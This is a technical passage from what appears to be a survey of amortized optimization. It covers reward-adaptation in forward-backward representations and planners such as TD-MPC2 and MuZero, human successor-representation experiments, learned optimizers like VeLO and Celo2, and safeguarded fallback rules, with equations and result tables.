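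Part of the shortfall comes from translating the reward into $z$. Suppose the system represents the true reward $r$ as $\hat r$ and follows the best policy for $\hat r$. Let $\hat M$ list the expected visits under this policy, and $M^*$ the visits under the best policy for $r$. Because the chosen policy is best under $\hat r$, we know that $\hat M \cdot \hat r \ge M^* \cdot \hat r$. Adding the difference to the regret gives

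$$M^* \cdot r - \hat M \cdot r \;\le\; (\hat M - M^*) \cdot (\hat r - r).$$

The regret is therefore zero if the reward is exactly right or if the error does not change where the policy goes. In the example, representing B's reward as 7 instead of 10 causes no regret, because the agent still goes left. Representing it as 4 sends the agent right and loses 5.

The standard method, least squares, minimizes the average error in the reward. If most states have low rewards, it can fit those closely while badly underestimating the few high ones. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares* starts from the least-squares answer, then adjusts $z$ to separate high-reward states more from low-reward ones while staying close to that answer. In the large maze above, this raised the success rate of forward-backward representations from 52.4% to 63.5%, but in another version of the maze it lowered the rate from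 51.5% to 45.7%.

The training data also limit which policies the system can offer. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that forward-backward models trained on data with poor coverage tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks of interest. For a simulated humanoid, they added a training term that favors movements resembling recorded human motion. The model then performed about as well on new rewards as methods trained for specific tasks. Users cannot remove the resulting preference for human-like movement by changing the reward; they would have to retrain the model.

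These tests also assume that someone can label states with their new rewards in advance. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that this is impossible when the reward comes from, say, a user's reactions, so the agent has to act to find out what the reward is. Bagot uses the model's own policies to explore and treats the choice among them as a trade-off between learning about the reward and collecting it.

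### Testing for stored values in people

Psychologists have used the differences between these designs to study how people make decisions. The main example is *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the same kind of task. Participants first see two sequences of three images, and each sequence ends in a reward. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 5 ends in a reward of 10, and the sequence 2, 4, 6 ends in a reward of 1.

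Participants then see only the later parts of the sequences, starting from images 3 and 4, with one of two changes. In *reward revaluation*, the rewards after images 5 and 6 are swapped. In *transition revaluation*, the rewards stay the same, but image 3 now leads to image 6 and image 4 leads to image 5. Participants then choose between images 1 and 2, which they have not seen since the change. Image 2 is now the better choice in both conditions.

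The following table gives the values that three kinds of learner would assign to images 1 and 2.

| What the learner uses | After reward revaluation | After transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Stored predictions of future images | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Fresh planning | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

A learner with stored values fails both tests because nothing has updated the values of images 1 and 2. A learner with stored predictions passes the reward test because image 1 still leads to image 5 and the learner has learned image 5's new value. It fails the transition test because its prediction for image 1 still ends at image 5.

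Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted to changes in both rewards and transitions, but more to changes in rewards. A second experiment added choices along the way and a third test, *policy revaluation*, in which new rewards made a different later choice best, as in the Left–Right problem. People again adapted better to simple reward changes than to changes in transitions or in the best policy. This suggests that people combine stored predictions with planning, since people relying on stored predictions alone would have failed the harder tests completely.

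A planner that learns about rewards faster than transitions would also show a difference between reward and transition revaluation, so that difference alone does not establish this. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which tested 130 low-risk drinkers in a related task, simulated such a planner with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. With these rates in the image task, the planner would reverse its preference after seeing the swapped rewards once. After seeing the swapped transitions once, it would still value image 1 at 7.3 and image 2 at 3.7. After seeing them twice, it would prefer image 2, but only by 5.59 to 5.41. Policy revaluation helps separate the explanations because it changes only the rewards, so this planner should adapt quickly.

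The evidence for stored predictions is weaker in other tasks. In a maze experiment, *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* (2026) found that successor-representation models explained people's choices less well than models combining planning with stored action values. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) gave people a two-step task with changing reward functions. Across three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, participants who learned the task appeared to reuse policies from earlier reward functions when given new ones, much as generalized policy improvement does.

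Researchers can run the same tests on an artificial agent by changing the reward or a transition near the end of a task, then checking its first choice before it revisits the start. They would need to stop the agent from replaying old experience between the change and the choice, since replay can update stored values without planning at the moment of choice. They would also need to know which tasks the agent had practiced, because an agent with a library of policies can pass a policy-revaluation test by reusing one it learned for an earlier reward.

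## Policies refined against the objective at run time

Iterative policies and planners use their objective to choose every action, so they can work with a new objective without retraining. An iterative policy adjusts its output several times using the gradient of the objective, while a planner scores many courses of action and picks the best. How much a new task can differ from the old one depends on the learned parts of the policy or planner, such as value estimates, proposals and models of the environment.

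### Direct and iterative policies

Marino and colleagues compared direct and iterative policies on the same robot-control tasks. In both designs the network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian over actions, written $\lambda$. The objective in state $x$ is

$$J(\lambda; x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi_\lambda}[Q(x,u)] + \alpha\, H(\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term is the average action value. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how varied the actions are, and $\alpha$ sets how much that variety counts. A direct policy computes $\lambda$ in one pass:

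$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(x).$$

An iterative policy starts from a standard guess, with a mean of zero and a spread of one. It then repeats the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(x, \lambda, \nabla_\lambda J).$$

The network $f_\phi$ receives its own current estimate and the gradient, which gives the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. It outputs a suggested value $\delta$ and a gate $\omega$ between 0 and 1, which combine with the old estimate as

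$$\lambda \leftarrow \omega \odot \lambda + (1-\omega) \odot \delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If the current mean is 0.5, the suggested mean is 1 and the gate is 0.8, the new mean is 0.6. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise $J$, so the network learns how far to move in response to a gradient. Adam and a standard sampling optimizer needed more than ten times as many iterations to reach comparable values of $J$.

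The tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and included making a one-legged hopper, a walker and a four-legged "ant" move forward. Marino and colleagues used five random seeds per task and five iterations per action. On every task, the iterative policy's returns (total rewards) matched or exceeded the direct policy's. Its amortization gap was similar or lower.

The gap estimate comes from 100 states. In each, 100 steps of Adam on $J$ started from the network's own answer, because a learned value network is usually accurate only near the current policy. This procedure finds the nearest peak, so it misses any better action farther away. Each agent also had its own value network, so the compared gaps are measured on slightly different objectives.

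The gaps were too small to matter once training had finished. Giving the direct policy 50 extra gradient steps per action at test time did not noticeably change its returns. Five extra iterations lowered the iterative policy's estimated gap further, but its returns stayed the same or fell slightly. Better optimization helped during training instead, by leading the agent to collect more useful experience. Part of that benefit came from variety, since the iterative policy could settle on different good actions when run repeatedly in the same state. A direct policy with a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian matched the iterative policy on two tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, but not on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

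Marino and colleagues also used HalfCheetah to test whether an iterative policy could handle a new objective. They trained the policy with an ordinary value network, then switched to value estimates that also used a learned model of the environment to look two steps ahead. Without retraining, the policy immediately performed as well as an agent trained with the model-based estimates.

This is a mild test, because the task and its reward stayed the same. Both estimates predict the future reward for running forward, so an action that scores well under one probably scores well under the other. Rewarding the robot for running backward would move the best actions much farther, possibly to places where the network was never given a gradient in training. The experiment supports the claim that iterative policies can follow changes in $J$, but only for changes about as large as those that occur as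 a value network improves.

### Why stronger optimizers exploit value errors

As with Amos's humanoid, optimizing an inaccurate $Q$ more thoroughly can reduce both the amortization gap and the returns. A small example shows how this risk grows with the amount of optimization.

A more thorough optimizer can have a smaller gap under the learned objective and still get a worse result. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and the value network predicts this correctly. Unfamiliar actions are worth only 8, and the network's predictions for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar action then has a 2.3% chance of getting a higher prediction than the familiar one. An optimizer that checks ten unfamiliar actions will choose one of them 21% of the time, and an optimizer that checks a hundred will do so 90% of the time. Whenever this happens, the chosen action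 is worth 2 less than the familiar one.

During training the problem feeds on itself, because inflated values become targets for the values of earlier states. A common remedy is to train two value networks and use the lower prediction, which equals their mean minus their standard deviation. Marino and colleagues generalized this to

$$\hat Q = \mu_Q - \beta\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $\beta = 1$ gives the usual rule. If the networks predict 10 and 14, the estimate is 10 with $\beta = 1$ and 7 with $\beta = 2.5$. The direct policy did well with $\beta = 1$. The iterative policy overestimated values more at that setting and needed $\beta = 1.5$ on Hopper and 2.5 elsewhere. Raising $\beta$ too far makes the estimates so pessimistic that learning suffers.

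Planners have the same weakness. TD-MPC2, a widely used planning system, learns a model of the environment, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy, and uses all four to search a few steps ahead. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high on a task with four action dimensions and 2,159% too high on a humanoid running task with 61.

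Lin and colleagues trace this to a mismatch: the value function evaluates the learned policy, but the planner chooses the agent's actions. If the planner avoids a mistake that the learned policy would make, the agent never experiences the mistake, and the value function keeps overestimating its value. They improved performance by adding a training penalty that keeps the learned policy close to actions the planner has taken.

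### Planning from a learned proposal

Even a planner with a perfect model and the correct reward still has to find good candidates to score. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, using model predictive control, which replans after every action. They gave the planner the true reward function, reasoning that operators control the reward in most robotics applications. The objective was therefore explicit and could be replaced just by supplying a different function.

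The experiments used two simulated robots, an ant with 8 joints and the OP3, a small humanoid with 20. In the hardest task, the robot had to reach one target pose after another from a set of thousands. The planner drew candidates either from an uninformed Gaussian or from a pre-trained proposal. The proposal was trained to copy the logged actions of a successful agent, but its inputs were only the robot's own joint positions and movements, not the target. It could therefore supply plausible movements but could not identify which of them would reach the pose.

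The table gives average scores for the better of Byravan and colleagues' two planning algorithms on the target-pose tasks. The planner looked 30 steps ahead with 2,000 samples and no value function, and they tuned its settings extensively.

| Source of actions | OP3, target pose | Ant, target pose | OP3, forward | OP3, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no planning | 9 | 197 | 5 | −14 |
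| Gaussian, planning with true simulator | 11 | 378 | 12 | 10 |
| Pre-trained proposal, no planning | 36 | 56 | 277 | 318 |
| Pre-trained proposal, planning with true simulator | 178 | 373 | 112 | 472 |
| Pre-trained proposal, planning with learned model | 170 | 420 | 247 | 473 |
| Trained agent, near-optimal | about 730 | about 650 | about 480 | about 570 |

On the OP3's target-pose task, planning with the true simulator and an uninformed proposal scored 11, barely more than acting at random, and the other planning algorithm scored 10. With the pre-trained proposal, planning reached 178, about five times the proposal's score alone but only a quarter of the trained agent's. Planning with the learned model scored almost as well as planning with the true simulator, so inaccurate predictions were not the main limit.

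A rough calculation suggests why random candidates fail on this robot. If a useful action needs each joint's command to be in the correct half of its range, a random action is useful about once in a million tries for 20 joints, compared with once in 256 for 8 joints. The planner also needs a whole sequence of such actions. As this would predict, the uninformed proposal did much better on the ant, which has 8 joints. On that robot, the pre-trained proposal added nothing when the planner used the true simulator.

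Planning could also reduce performance. On the OP3's forward walk, planning with the true simulator cut the pre-trained proposal's score from 277 to 112. A planner without a value function may choose a fast movement that leads to a fall just beyond its horizon, and a fall ends the episode.

Byravan and colleagues trained proposals from scratch while the planner was running. The planner chose about half of the actions, and a standard reinforcement learning method trained the proposal on the results. The combined system learned the target-pose task faster than the same method without planning, but the proposal alone did no better than that baseline. When behavioral cloning was added to train the proposal to copy the actions taken, it performed as well without the planner as with it.

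This kind of distillation eliminates planning computation at run time without reducing performance on the training task, but the resulting policy can't be given a new objective the way the planner can.

A proposal that ignores the target can in principle serve any task with the same body. Byravan and colleagues tested this by starting training with an old proposal and gradually replacing it with a new one. Learning was faster when the old proposal came from the same task, but an old proposal from a different task slowed learning and lowered final performance, especially on the OP3. This happened both when moving from forward walking to target poses and when moving from target poses to backward walking.

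Their explanation is that the forward-walking proposal was too narrow, while the target-pose proposal was broad but rarely produced anything like walking backward. Final performance fell even though the schedule phased out the old proposal, perhaps because the old proposal had determined which experience the new policy learned from. Since training continued after each transfer, these results do not measure how well a frozen planner would do on the new task.

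Transferring the dynamics model helped little, even on the task it was trained on. Engineers often expect these models to transfer well because a body's dynamics barely depend on the task. Here the bottleneck seems to have been the missing proposal, and a better model could not compensate for it.

### Newer planners and their starting points

Later systems have improved the proposal and reduced the computation the search needs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* that TD-MPC2's policy performed far worse than its planner at making a simulated dog or humanoid run, but not at making a simpler walker run. Their system, BMPC, trains the policy to imitate the planner, and the improved policy then guides the next round of planning. BMPC outperformed earlier methods on a set of 42 control tasks, with the clearest improvement on the hard locomotion tasks.

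*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) replaces the sampling planner with gradient ascent. Its planner takes five action sequences from the policy, improves each with a single gradient step through the learned model, and carries out the first action of the best one. With a three-step horizon, it evaluates the model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's sampling planner. On 24 tasks, the mean score of trained BMPC agents was 20.5% higher with this planner than with BMPC's own.

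The gain depended on the policy that supplied the starting points. When Spieler and Behnke replaced that policy with a Gaussian, they compensated with 512 candidates and five gradient steps.

| Method | Acrobot Swingup | Humanoid Run | Humanoid Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and gradient planning | 596 | 531 | 4,348 |
| Policy alone | 564 | 458 | 2,117 |
| Gradient planning from a Gaussian | 554 | 7 | 842 |

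Planning from random guesses worked nearly as well as planning from the policy on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, but failed almost completely on Humanoid Run. Unlike a sampling planner, gradient ascent can improve a poor candidate, but it apparently still needs to start near a good solution in a problem with this many dimensions.

With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, the gradient planner averaged 433 on one group of tasks, above the policy's 367 but well below the sampling planner's 657. Spieler and Behnke attribute the sampling planner's higher score to its more varied candidates. That variety may matter more after the objective changes, when every candidate from the old policy could be a poor starting point, although they did not test this.

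### What search can find with learned values and models

MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, plans with a model that it learns from experience. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and the policy's future choices, but not what the environment will look like. This training doesn't require the model to represent features that don't affect the reward, though a new reward might depend on them.

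MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. At each point in the tree it follows the action that maximizes

$$Q(x,u) + c\,\pi(u \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(x,b)}}{1 + N(x,u)}.$$

$N(x,u)$ is the number of times the search has tried action $u$, the sum runs over all actions $b$, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is an exploration bonus proportional to $\pi(u \mid x)$, the learned policy's probability for the action. After 100 visits, an untried action with a probability of 0.5 has a bonus of 6.25, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.0125. If values range from 0 to 1, the search will probably not try the second action unless its estimated value is close to the best.

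*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested what this search contributes by removing it from different stages of MuZero. With random behavior scored as 0% and the full system as 100%, an agent that never looked more than one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using search only during training, both to choose actions and to improve the policy, raised this to 90.3%. Adding search during evaluation brought it to 100%, and this mattered much more in Acrobot and Go than in most other environments.

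More search at evaluation did not reliably help. With 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the normal system's. When the true simulator replaced the learned model, the median score was higher than the normal system's, but only by about 2 points.

The largest failure came from switching to breadth-first search, which does not use the policy's preferences. Performance collapsed even in the true simulator. Since the simulator made no errors, Hamrick and colleagues blamed the value function. They concluded that it was probably least accurate for actions that the policy rarely took, which breadth-first search tries as often as any others.

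They also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man-like game and tested them on new ones. The reward stayed the same, so this is an instance shift. Search with the true simulator helped somewhat, particularly for agents trained on few mazes, but scores leveled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would achieve, and fell again with very large numbers of simulations. Even with a correct model and reward, search could not make up for a value function and policy that generalized badly.

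The learned model is itself inaccurate for some action sequences and policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents in each of three environments and compared the model's predicted rewards for action sequences with the true ones. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the two environments where the models could predict ten steps ahead.

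He and colleagues then tested planning without the value network, so that its errors could not interfere. When the search considered all actions equally, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the learned policy guided the search, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the true model. It did not help in Breakout. The policy made the search faster and kept it among action sequences that the model could predict.

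This makes it hard to adapt to a new objective, which may call for actions that were useless under the old one. The policy gives those actions little probability, and the values and the model are least reliable for them. A search guided by the old policy therefore has trouble finding the right plan, but removing that guidance exposes the search to errors in the values and the model.

### How much of the old task survives

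In a planner with a short horizon, an old value function can determine much of the behavior even if the planner has the exact new reward. In the Left–Right problem from the previous section, A's reward might fall from 10 to 0 while B stays at 0 and C at 5. A planner that looks one step ahead would still use the stored value of 10 for the state after Left, so it would go left and get no reward. A planner that looks two steps ahead would use the new rewards for A and B, which are both 0, and go right for 5.

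More generally, a planner with a horizon of $H$ steps gives each plan the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r_{\text{new}}(x_t, u_t) + \gamma^H V_{\text{old}}(x_H).$$

Suppose the old values differ from the best achievable values under the new reward by at most $\epsilon$. Each plan's score is then off by at most $\gamma^H \epsilon$, so even with a perfect model and an exhaustive search, a single decision can fall short of the best one by up to $2\gamma^H\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is $1.94\,\epsilon$ for a horizon of 3 steps, $1.48\,\epsilon$ for 30 and $0.10\,\epsilon$ for 300. A three-step planner's scores can therefore contain almost all of the error in its old values. As before, these errors matter only if they change the ranking of the plans.

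Lengthening the horizon makes the planner depend less on the value function but more on the model. In a bound that Lin and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the contribution of value errors shrinks with $\gamma^H$, while the contribution of model errors accumulates over the steps. Longer horizons sometimes lowered scores in Spieler and Behnke's tests, possibly because of accumulated model errors.

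The reward can also be out of date if the planner learned it from experience. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for this that resembles the reward-revaluation experiments with people. An agent first learns a task with two end points, worth 4 and 2. The value of the first then drops to 1, and for a while the agent experiences only the area around that end point. An agent that plans with an updated model should now head for the second end point from almost everywhere, even though it has not revisited the rest of the environment.

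In a small grid world, a planner that recomputed all its values from its learned model adapted immediately. A planner that used the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state lost the equivalent of about 1,700 training steps, and a method without a model lost about 15,000. MuZero did not adapt effectively either, even on a simple task.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted poorly. They identified several reasons an old task can continue to influence an agent. One is a value function that changes only in the states the agent visits, which they think partly explains MuZero's result. Another is a model that predicts several steps ahead without being given the later actions, because it has learned where the old policy would go and continues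 to predict that behavior. In their grid world, planners with these flaws mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while a model-free method kept going to the old end point and collected its reduced reward.

An outdated policy or value network cannot explain PlaNet's failure, because PlaNet has neither and chooses actions by searching with its learned model. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* examined DreamerV2's reward predictions directly.

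In that 2023 paper's experiments, an agent with a large store of past experience kept learning from outdated samples, so its reward model still predicted the old reward. A small store fixed that prediction, but the agent then forgot the reward at the other target. DreamerV2 and PlaNet both adapted when the agent discarded old samples only from the area that had changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) reports similar improvements from using separate models for different parts of the environment.

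Operators who supply the new reward as a function, as Byravan and colleagues did, avoid this problem. Some newer systems are designed to let them do so. The model in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) predicts the reward from a small set of symbolic features, so it can adapt to new rewards over those features without further interaction. Other recent models, such as the one in *LaLa-World* (October 2026), predict only future states. *LaLa-World* trains its model without any reward and then searches for actions that lead to a goal image.

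A planner of that kind has no built-in bias toward the old task, but its model still depends on the data it learned from. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) note that planning can fail when a frozen model is used in unfamiliar conditions. They update the model after each short burst of action, using the difference between what it predicted and what happened. Even one gradient step per update substantially improved success at reaching goals.

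How much the old task still affects the planner therefore depends on which parts the planner keeps. Old rewards and values rank outcomes, so they can make the planner pursue the old goal, and more search may only make it better at doing so. An old dynamics model predicts outcomes without ranking them, so its errors are more likely to cause failure at the new task than success at the old one. The effect of an old proposal depends on the amount of search. With little search, the planner's actions stay close to those of the old policy and can look like pursuit of the old goal. With enough search and accurate scores, that resemblance should fade.

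Engineers can separate these causes by replacing one part at a time, much as He and colleagues did with MuZero's policy and model. If behavior still favors the old goal after they switch to a uniform proposal and the true simulator, the remaining possible causes are the value function and the reward model.

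## Learned optimizers on unfamiliar tasks

A planner can have the right reward and still search badly because its learned parts were trained on an earlier task. Learned optimizers, which train neural networks, have a simpler version of this problem. They receive the gradient of the current objective at every step, and only the rule that turns gradients into updates was learned on earlier tasks.

### How a learned optimizer works

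A learned optimizer replaces the fixed formula of gradient descent with a small neural network. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, describe one update in the most common design. The optimizer takes the gradient for every weight and updates its running averages of recent gradients and squared gradients. It combines these numbers into a list of features for each weight, then rescales each feature by its typical size within the layer. The small network maps the features of a weight to a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the weight $\theta$ changes by

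$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants. The same small network handles every weight, so it can train a model of any size.

Researchers call the training of the small network itself *meta-training*. *Celo* (2025) describes it as two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model with the current rule on a sampled task $\tau$, which consists of a model, a dataset and a loss $f_\tau$. The outer problem adjusts the rule's own weights, $\phi$, according to how well the inner training went. A typical outer objective is the total loss over $N$ inner steps:

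$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_\tau(\theta_n)\Big].$$

One way to solve the outer problem is to unroll the inner training and differentiate through all its steps. Over long runs, these gradients tend to explode or vanish, so recent systems mostly use *evolution strategies*. These methods add random noise $\epsilon$ to the rule's weights, run the inner training with $\phi + \epsilon$ and with $\phi - \epsilon$, and compare the resulting losses, written $\mathcal{L}$. With $P$ noise samples of standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimated gradient is

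$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i\,\big[\mathcal{L}(\phi+\epsilon_i) - \mathcal{L}(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big].$$

### A second amortization gap

A learned optimizer is semi-amortized, but its update rule is one function shared by all the training tasks, just as a variational autoencoder's encoder is one function shared by all the images. Let $J_\tau(\phi)$ be the loss on task $\tau$ after $N$ steps with rule $\phi$, and let $\hat\phi$ be the rule that meta-training produced. The shortfall on the task then splits in two:

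$$J_\tau(\hat\phi) - \min_\theta f_\tau(\theta) = \underbrace{J_\tau(\hat\phi) - \min_\phi J_\tau(\phi)}_{\text{second-level gap}} + \underbrace{\min_\phi J_\tau(\phi) - \min_\theta f_\tau(\theta)}_{\text{left by the best rule}}.$$

The second-level gap is the loss from using the shared rule instead of the best rule of the same form for this task. In the earlier example with the objective $5(y+2)^2$, gradient descent diverged with a step size of 0.25, but a step size of 0.1 would have reached the minimum in one step. Both rules use correct gradients of the new objective, so the entire regret is second-level gap. Running the rule with a step size of 0.25 for longer increases this gap. Iterative policies and MAML have the same two-level structure.

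### From digit classifiers to VeLO

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a small recurrent network as the update rule. They meta-trained it by unrolling 100-step runs on a digit classifier with one layer of 20 sigmoid units. On that task, it beat Adam and other standard optimizers with tuned learning rates. It also beat them when the classifier had 40 units or two layers, and when runs lasted 200 steps. The rule no longer worked when the classifier used ReLU units. It received gradients as accurate as before, but the new units changed how training unfolds.

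A natural response is to meta-train on more tasks. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this in *VeLO*, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip) to meta-train an optimizer on a wide variety of models and datasets. A larger recurrent network takes information about each layer as input and generates the weights of the tiny network that updates that layer. VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, which were similar to those in meta-training, and more than four times faster on about half of them.

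Metz and colleagues also report where VeLO failed. It did worse than tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a model that predicts properties of materials, VeLO was far better than the baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 steps or more its results got worse even in absolute terms. It also did poorly when training continued from weights that were not random, because every run in meta-training had started from random weights. When VeLO was used with one reinforcement learning method to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot learned only to stand in place.

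Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO against five conventional optimizers at default settings on four larger workloads from a standard benchmark. Adam reached the training target within the time limit on all four workloads, while VeLO reached it on only one, taking 13,215 seconds to Adam's 9,277. VeLO did better on validation data, reaching three targets to Adam's one. Rezk and colleagues suggest this was partly because several workloads were prone to overfitting, so less thorough training helped.

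VeLO must also be given the number of training steps in advance, and Rezk and colleagues found that this setting affected the results. Given 75% of the full step count, VeLO reached the training target on one workload and missed it on another. Given the full count, it missed the target on the first workload and reached it on the second. They argue that weak generalization undermines the case for VeLO, because the compute used to train it can only be justified by gains on new tasks.

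### Results from 2026

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) got better generalization from only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. Their four training tasks used small networks to classify images of 8 by 8 pixels, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. The resulting rule outperformed VeLO and a tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. That model was about a million times larger than those in meta-training. The rule also beat both optimizers on an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps. On Atari games it matched tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

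Part of the explanation is that Celo2 learns less. The user tunes the overall step size, as with Adam, and the system rescales every learned update to a standard size. On a small language model, this rescaling lowered the validation loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Moudgil and colleagues report that their earlier system, Celo, failed on large tasks because it learned a step-size schedule as well as the update rule. The best step size varies greatly between tasks, as in the toy example, so leaving it to the user removes a large source of the second-level gap. Janson and colleagues found that adding conventional learning-rate schedules and weight decay could substantially improve older learned optimizers.

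Celo2 also borrows from hand-designed optimizers. It uses AdamW for some parameters and, for weight matrices, a step from Muon, a strong recent optimizer that evens out each update across directions. On a language model with 124 million parameters, a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in the learned rule reached effectively the same validation loss as Muon (3.35588 versus 3.35636).

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, changed the meta-training instead. Ordinary meta-training restarts every task from random weights, so the rule is trained far more on early steps than on late ones. Their method, ELO, saves the model at the lowest loss reached in a run and resumes from one of these saved points 80% of the time. To keep this stable, ELO first trains the rule to imitate a conventional optimizer, then gradually shifts to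 training it to reduce the loss itself. The team meta-trained on the same kind of tiny image tasks, then used the rule to train two large image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, for 50,000 steps. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, tuned | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple per-weight rule, ordinary meta-training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
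| Simple per-weight rule, ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, ordinary meta-training | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Nobody can search every possible rule to measure the second-level gap exactly, but this table gives a lower bound. The two versions of the simple rule have the same form and differ only in their learned weights, so the ordinary version's second-level gap on ViT-B/16 is at least 43 percentage points of accuracy. Better meta-training produced the better rule without using any model like ViT-B/16.

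The comparison with hand-designed optimizers is closer. In the image comparison, which did not include Muon, the learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW. Celo2 with ELO beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon won at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

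### Falling back on a conventional optimizer

A learned rule can reduce the loss quickly at first and later diverge. A *safeguard* tests each proposed update and replaces any that fail with conventional ones.

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, base the test on how far one conventional update $T$ would still move the proposed solution $y$. This distance is zero at a solution. The safeguard accepts $y$ if

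$$\|y - T(y)\| \le \alpha\,\mu,$$

where $\alpha < 1$ and $\mu$ tracks the distances at earlier accepted updates. Comparing with past progress instead of only the latest step lets the rule get temporarily worse, which some good learned rules do. For convex problems that meet mild conditions, Heaton and colleagues prove that the sequence approaches the set of solutions whatever the learned rule proposes. In one test on unfamiliar data, the safeguard intervened at only three steps.

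Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, use a simpler test that computes both updates and keeps the one with the lower loss. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a gradient step of size $1/L$ from $w$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/(2L)$. The guard accepts a learned update only if it does better than the gradient step, so every step makes at least this much progress. If the loss also curves upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction, then $\|\nabla f(w)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(f(w) - f^\star)$, where $f^\star$ is the minimum loss. Each step therefore satisfies

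$$f(w_{k+1}) - f^\star \le \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{L}\Big)\big(f(w_k) - f^\star\big).$$

In the toy example, suppose the fallback is gradient descent with a step size of 0.05. The guard would reject every step of the bad rule, and the regret after five steps would be about 0.07 instead of over 4,000.

Vítků and colleagues tested their guard with a rule meta-trained on 100-step runs of a small digit classifier. Even on that task, the unguarded rule began to diverge after about 1,000 steps, while the guarded version kept improving. On convolutional networks, the unguarded rule diverged almost immediately, and the guarded version did about as well as its fallback, plain stochastic gradient descent. On a dataset of two-dimensional spirals, the guarded version eventually outperformed both the unguarded rule and stochastic gradient descent.

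The guarantee assumes that the guard can compare losses accurately, but the guard estimates them from a few batches of data. On one dataset, the guarded optimizer started to diverge after about 20,000 steps, when the differences in loss had become smaller than the noise in the estimates. Using more batches fixed this. Neural network losses are also not convex, so the guarantee covers at best convergence to a local minimum. It also depends on the fallback, because if the learned rule never helps, the system still has the fallback's second-level gap.

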